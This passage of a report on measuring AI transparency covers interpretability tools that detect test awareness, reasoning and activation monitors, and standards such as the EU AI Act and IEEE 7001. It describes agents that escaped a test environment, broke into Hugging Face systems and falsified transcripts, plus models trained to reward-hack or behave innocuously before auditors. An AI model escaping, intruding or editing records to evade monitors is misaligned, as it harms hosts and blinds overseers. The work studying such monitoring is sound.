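Anthropic has used these translations to look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested, since it might behave differently in real use. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and tended to mention it less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The frequency of these mentions also changed as expected when the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

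The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. The researchers translated 50 random tokens from each transcript into descriptions and counted the transcript as positive if a grader found awareness in any of them. If the grader were wrong about 1 description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, which the researchers treated as the approximate noise level. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. They reported that the grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested, but a rate slightly above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

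The measure also missed some awareness in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. The translations showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, partly because they came from a sample of only 50 tokens in a response several thousand tokens long.

In another experiment, AI agents used the translations to investigate why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had secretly trained it to exploit known errors in how a scoring model rates answers. When no agents had access to the training data, those with the translation tool found the cause more often than those without it. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports. The result is better evidence of usefulness than a reconstruction score, but it does not show how well a human auditor would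 do with the same translations.

### Monitors in production

Anthropic used its translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team also sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may become less informative. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

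Anthropic also scores internal readouts when it audits a model (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the signs of a given mental state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the state to a specific choice or action. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's.

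One objection in the post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A mention of a test in the readout just before a refusal does not show that the model would have agreed without this awareness. To find out, the company could suppress the awareness, run the same cases again and count how many choices change.

OpenAI's deployed monitor reads the reasoning that AI agents write. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at the company escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, according to Henry, but the monitor was not running at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.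 Even a monitor that interprets reasoning very well can fail if agents can edit the text it is given.

### Whether the reader is a person or a model

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing from the available evidence. It requires less of an explanation than faithfulness does, because reasoning that leaves out most of what influenced an agent can still show that the agent plans to delete a log file.

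The definition in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* allows human or automated readers, but the main published measurements use automated ones. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a metric and three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint. A process test examines how the model reached its result. An outcome-property test looks in the reasoning for signs of something the tester can establish from the result, such as the agent's completion of a secret harmful task. That result is often hard to label correctly, so a monitor may lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label.

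*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. When a weak model monitored a stronger one, giving the weak model more time to think improved its detection, and the improvement was greater when it could read the strong model's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped.

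METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other models, so a model is the appropriate reader when evaluating many of the monitors in use. But a high score with a model as the reader doesn't show that a person could follow the same text. A model can search 100 pages of repetitive reasoning for one suspicious sentence without getting tired, and may recognise abbreviations that would confuse a person. Longer reasoning could therefore improve the score while making a human investigator's work harder.

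Common standards are still lacking, and the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

When a monitor raises an alert, a person still has to check whether it is correct. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It will produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A score based on a model's reading does not measure whether the flagged reasoning helps people tell the two apart.

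## What a standard measure of transparency would require

A regulator that wanted to fail a credit model for being too opaque would need a test, a pass mark, and evidence that people are better able to use or check models that pass than models that fail. The main standards and laws provide only part of this. Most specify what information a developer should supply but set no minimum for how well anyone must understand it.

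### Standards and legal duties

In September 2025, the international standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It matches explanation methods to the objectives of different groups, including industry, policy makers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents it as a practical framework for explaining decisions to the people they affect. A bank could use it to choose a method for its loan officers, but its scope is guidance and includes no threshold. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO, 2025), a taxonomy of the information that different groups may need about an AI system, has no threshold in its scope either.

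IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to a scale. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works in general. Level 3 requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires one that tells users what the system would do in a given situation. An assessor can check whether a system reaches each level, but the levels mainly measure what the system provides, so a robot with a "why did you do that?" button could probably reach level 3 even if most users misunderstood the answers. Whoever specifies the system also chooses which level it must reach.

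The EU's AI Act requires transparency but sets no numerical measure of it. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must make them "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. Models that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, but models that detect financial fraud are exempt. VDE, a German technology association, says explainability supports the transparency duty by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers.

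The duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to give companies more time, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which include credit models, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

A pass mark for transparency would most naturally belong in those standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, as a listing from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia shows. They have since split it into three parts:

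- Part 1, logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft from May 2026, and the Danish consultation on it closed in August.
- Part 2, transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The German standards body lists a draft edition for January 2027, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, where the title is still "Accuracy and robustness".
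- Part 3, human oversight. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October.

All three parts are still drafts, so none of them sets a binding threshold. The transparency part is the furthest behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out a plan to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. Providers can use a published standard to demonstrate compliance only after the Commission harmonises it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of these standards more transparent.

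The logging draft will matter for measuring transparency, although logs cannot show that anyone understood a model. It covers events that help deployers monitor a system and events that may indicate a substantial modification. Without such records, nobody could later reconstruct which version of a credit model produced a score, what the explanation showed and what the loan officer did next.

### What existing evaluations measure

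Researchers have proposed many ways to evaluate transparency, but most assess documents or opinions. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies published between January 2019 and July 2025 and classified each by its main form of evaluation.

| Main form of evaluation | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Checklist | 9 |
| Expert judgement or narrative analysis | 5 |
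| Output of explanation methods such as SHAP | 4 |
| Survey of people's perceptions | 4 |
| Composite index | 3 |
| Weighted score | 2 |
| Rating scale | 1 |

None of these categories tests what people can do with the information. A checklist can confirm that a bank has recorded its model's purpose and data sources. One of the two weighted scores grades documentation by its quantity, freshness and accuracy, and relies on a reviewer's judgement. The four studies based on explanation methods treat an explanation as evidence of transparency, which makes sense only if the explanation is faithful and the reader can use it.

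Only 6 of the 28 studies involved stakeholders, and those usually did so only once. Most studies evaluated a system at a single point in time, so they would not show whether retraining had made the model harder to understand. Few compared their method with any other, and the studies together earned only 46% of the available marks for this criterion in the review's quality assessment.

The studies also made little use of the law. Karanxha and Ofem report that 19 of them refer to legal or ethical frameworks, but only 4 link specific obligations to specific measurements. (They describe another 20 as partly or informally aligned, which does not fit with the total of 19.)

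The review probably missed relevant work. The searches returned about 60,000 results, but the reviewers stopped reading each list after ten irrelevant results in a row and assessed 542 articles. They also excluded papers that dealt only with explainability and did not mention transparency, which would rule out many experiments with explanations. The review therefore covers research labelled as transparency evaluation better than it covers the wider evidence on whether people understand models.

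### Cards, ordered tests and reusable experiments

Better reporting would make computed scores easier to compare. The Evaluation Card that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose has twelve fields in four groups.

| Group | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | name; property measured; whether the evidence comes from a computer, from people doing simplified tasks or from experts in real settings |
| Scope | type of model, data and explanation; assumptions |
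| Validation | available code; tests of the score; ways to game it; known failures |
| Relationships | similar scores; which one takes priority if they conflict; limitations |

A card would discourage developers from using a purely technical score as evidence about human readers, because it would have to state what kind of evidence the score rests on. Gipiškis and Kurasova call it a minimal standard. The card does not settle which properties a good explanation should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. It also requires no particular validation, and authors can mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason, so a complete card could contain no evidence that the score helps anyone.

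The card also needs a field that states whether higher or lower scores are better. A smaller area is better with the usual deletion score, but the worked example treats higher scores as better. It describes a method that exploits unnatural inputs as achieving a "high" score, and notes that duplicate features can make a good explanation's score "artificially low". Someone who combined this card with results from other papers could rank the explanations backwards.

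Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a series of tests for explanations in medical imaging. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the framework is a research proposal and not a rule. The tests come in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: do similar images get similar explanations?
2. Plausibility: does the explanation match what an expert would mark?
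3. Fidelity: does it reflect how the model works?
4. Usefulness: do clinicians perform better or faster with it?

An explanation has to pass the first three tests before clinicians spend time on the fourth. Lago and colleagues applied the first three to heatmaps for a network that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. One heatmap method, Ablation CAM, did better than another, Eigen CAM, on both plausibility and fidelity. The researchers did not test usefulness, and they set no thresholds because they believe each application needs its own.

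The order of the tests could remove the explanations that matter most. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that revealed this would be faithful but implausible, so it would fail the second test and never reach a clinician. Explanations should not have to be plausible when their purpose is to expose faults.

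*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar of 20 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. The participants tried to make evaluations easier to compare by designing experiments that other researchers could reuse.

| Purpose | Task | Comparison | Main outcomes |
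| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve a model | Experts correct a tumour classifier's labels on 20 images | with and without explanations | accuracy of the experts and of the retrained model |
| Audit a model | Applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs assess a hiring model's fairness | six interface designs | perceived fairness, understanding, satisfaction and trust |
| Support a decision | Nurses decide who gets an intensive care bed, first alone and then with a model's ranking | two kinds of explanation and none | correct choices, and how often nurses follow right and wrong advice |

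These are plans without results or pass marks, and they vary in quality. The audit relies heavily on questionnaires, although people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. For the tumour experiment, the seminar recommends including about three mistakes among the 20 images, so that experts do not lose trust in the model. Fifty experts would have only about 150 chances to catch a mistake, and if they all saw the same images, the result would depend on about three mistakes.

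The intensive care experiment is the strongest of the three. It has a baseline without explanations, and it records each nurse's first choice, so researchers can see whether the model led a nurse to change a right answer to a wrong one. A similar experiment would be harder to run with loan officers because, as the seminar's report points out, nobody learns the outcome of a refused loan.

Like Lago and colleagues, the seminar participants would check explanations by computer before testing them with people, though the participants' first checks cover only fidelity and stability. Checking by computer first saves money if the computed scores can identify explanations that will not help. If they cannot, researchers may discard useful explanations before anyone has tried them.

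### A sequence for validating a measure

The evidence needed for a standard measure could be built up in seven steps:

1. Fix the reader and the task. "Engineers finding faults in a credit model" is specific enough to test, but "users understanding AI" is not.
2. Build test models whose true reasons are known, so that researchers can tell a faithful explanation from a convincing one.
3. Measure what people achieve with the explanations, without them and with fake ones, under conditions close to real work.
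4. Choose a computed score and test whether it predicts those results for new datasets and new readers.
5. Set a threshold based on what mistakes cost.
6. Try to raise the score without making the explanations more helpful.
7. Repeat the validation when the model or its data changes.

Researchers have attempted several of these steps separately. Baer and colleagues, for instance, varied how correct an explanation was and measured the effect on people. The fourth step has rarely succeeded. Liedeker and colleagues found that one score was positively related to people's ratings on one dataset and negatively related on another.

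A correlation between a computed score and the helpfulness of today's explanations is not enough to validate the score, because the score might stop tracking helpfulness once developers design explanations to raise it. A similar problem arose in medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. Researchers therefore need to change the explanations deliberately and check that people's performance changes along with the score.

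They also need to compare many explanations. A correlation between the score and people's performance has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant with 12 versions of an explanation, but only about 0.36 with 30.

### An illustrative test of a monitoring dashboard

Suppose a bank is considering a dashboard that adds attribution alerts to its usual monitoring of its credit model. All figures in this example are invented.

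The readers are the bank's engineers. Their task is to review a week of data in ten minutes and decide whether to leave the model alone, repair a data feed or retrain the model.

The researchers train a credit model on artificial applications that follow a known rule, then change its inputs one at a time to confirm which fields it relies on. They prepare 120 test weeks, half of them faulty. In some faulty weeks, a supplier reports income in pence instead of pounds. In others, credit bureau records are missing or each applicant is listed with somebody else's income. The healthy weeks include harmless changes, such as a new type of phone. The researchers leave out recessions that change who defaults without changing the applications, since no dashboard of this kind could detect them.

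Forty engineers each judge 60 weeks of monitoring data, 20 with each of three dashboards, in random order. The first dashboard has only ordinary monitoring. The second adds real attribution alerts. The third is a control, which instead adds equally frequent fake alerts that name a random field. Each engineer needs about ten hours, or about 400 hours in total.

The outcome is money saved, which requires some assumptions about costs. The bank estimates that one real week in 20 is faulty, that failing to repair a fault costs £100,000 and that a needless repair costs £5,000. The average saving per week, compared with ordinary monitoring, is

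saving = 0.05 × £100,000 × G − 0.95 × £5,000 × H

where G is the increase in the share of faulty weeks that engineers repair correctly, and H is the increase in the share of healthy weeks in which they make a needless repair.

| Dashboard | Faulty weeks repaired correctly | Healthy weeks left alone | Saving per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary monitoring | 50% | 80% | n/a |
| With fake alerts | 51% | 74% | −£235 |
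| With real alerts | 66% | 78% | £705 |

The bank sets its pass mark before the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the saving must be entirely above £200, the weekly cost of running the alerts, and the real alerts must save more than the fake ones. If every decision is independent, the interval runs from about £270 to £1,140, so the dashboard passes. The true interval would be wider if the alerts helped much more with some faults than with others.

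A pass mark based on accuracy would have reversed the verdict. Over 100 real weeks, the alerts would lead to 0.8 more correct repairs but 1.9 more needless ones, so engineers would make more wrong decisions overall. The verdict also depends on how much an unrepaired fault costs the bank. At £10,000 per fault, the same alerts would lose about £15 a week before running costs. The fraud analysts' results changed under more realistic conditions, which suggests that engineers who know faults are rare may behave differently from those who see one every other week.

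So far the bank has tested one dashboard but no computed score. Suppose a candidate score is the share of faulty weeks in which the top alert names the right field, minus the share of healthy weeks with any alert. To validate it, the researchers build 30 versions of the dashboard with different attribution methods and alert rules. Testing them all with the same number of decisions per version would take 4,000 hours of engineers' time. That is too much for most banks, though a regulator or a group of banks could share the cost.

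Suppose 12 of the 30 versions pass with the engineers, and a cutoff on the computed score accepts 11 versions, 10 of which are among those 12. With so few versions, the cutoff's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, and the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the results. They therefore apply the same cutoff to another bank's model and engineers. If it accepts nine versions there and only five of them pass with the engineers, the score cannot yet replace an experiment with people.

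A separate team then tries to game the score, for example by writing software that recognises the planted faults. If the test always multiplies incomes by exactly 100, the software can raise an alert for that pattern and none for real faults. The rigged credit model used a similar trick when it gave innocuous answers to any inputs it detected as an auditor's artificial ones. Keeping some test faults secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder.

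After each retraining, the bank can run the planted faults through the new model overnight and recompute the score. It should repeat a smaller test with engineers if the score falls, a new supplier provides the data, or the model starts to rely on different fields. Because retraining can shift credit between correlated features, engineers who are used to the old alerts may misread the new ones. For a language model that its developer updates every few weeks, an experiment with people might take longer than the model stays in service.

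### Whether one number is possible

Regulators and buyers have good reasons to want a single number for transparency. Without one, two auditors who disagree about whether a credit model is "sufficiently transparent" have no agreed way to settle it. A bank that buys its model from an outside supplier could write a minimum score into the contract, and developers could compare methods more easily than with the hundreds of scores in use now.

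A standard measure may be possible even though people have different needs. Drivers have different habits, but official fuel consumption figures from a standard test are still useful if cars that use less fuel in the test generally use less on the road. Similarly, a transparency score could use a standard reader and task, as long as explanations that do well in the test also tend to do well with other readers and tasks.

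The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a single measure to work across datasets and purposes. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, the ranking of explanation methods changed from one set of images to another. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar recommend different criteria for different purposes. They consider the joint performance of people and AI the main outcome for decision support, but irrelevant to an audit.

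When user groups rank explanation methods differently, the average scores depend on how much weight each group gets. Suppose feature attributions score 70 with engineers and 45 with loan officers, while counterfactuals score 50 and 60. With equal weights, attributions have the higher average, 57.5 to 55. If loan officers count three times as much because there are more of them, counterfactuals have the higher average, 57.5 to 51.25. No experiment can determine those weights, because they reflect a judgement about whom the system should serve. An average can also hide a complete failure for one group, such as applicants who learn nothing from their explanations.

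A single published transparency score would also give developers an incentive to cheat. Volkswagen responded to a similar incentive by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running.

One number makes more sense for a single reader and task, such as the weekly saving from the dashboard. A regulator could then require a profile, with a separate result for each group that needs to understand the system. For a credit model, it might look like this:

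| Reader | Task | Result to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | find and repair a fault | saving compared with ordinary monitoring |
| Loan officer | overrule a bad score | cost of wrong decisions compared with seeing the score alone |
| Refused applicant | choose a change that would lead to approval | share of chosen changes that the model accepts |

The applicant's result is the easiest to check, because a tester can enter each proposed change into the model and read the new decision.

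A profile would resemble IEEE 7001, which already gives each group its own level, but it would report what people achieved rather than which features the system offered. A law could make it enforceable by setting a minimum for each row. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to state their system's intended purpose, which could determine which rows are compulsory. A provider that had skipped an experiment would have to write "not tested".

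Profiles also have drawbacks. A small supplier might not be able to afford three experiments, and buyers could still disagree about which of two suppliers was better if each did well on different rows. A provider could also make a test easier by defining the reader narrowly, for example as an engineer who had helped build the model.

A language model could simulate the engineer and judge all 120 test weeks with all 30 dashboards, a total of 3,600 trials, in far less time than people would need. But its judgments would produce another computed score, which would have to pass the same tests of whether it predicts what people do. Neither language models nor scorers trained on people's ratings have reliably predicted this yet.

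The simulation may be more useful for choosing which explanations to test with people. The bank could test the five dashboards that the simulated engineer used best and three chosen at random from the rest, which would take about 1,070 hours instead of 4,000. The random ones matter because a language model might find a fault in the raw data without the alerts, and so rank a dashboard low even though it would help a person. If one of those three did well with the engineers, the bank would know its simulation was discarding good dashboards.

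The bank would also have to keep using the same version of the language model. Otherwise, a change in the simulated engineer could raise or lower a dashboard's score even if the dashboard and the credit model stayed the same.
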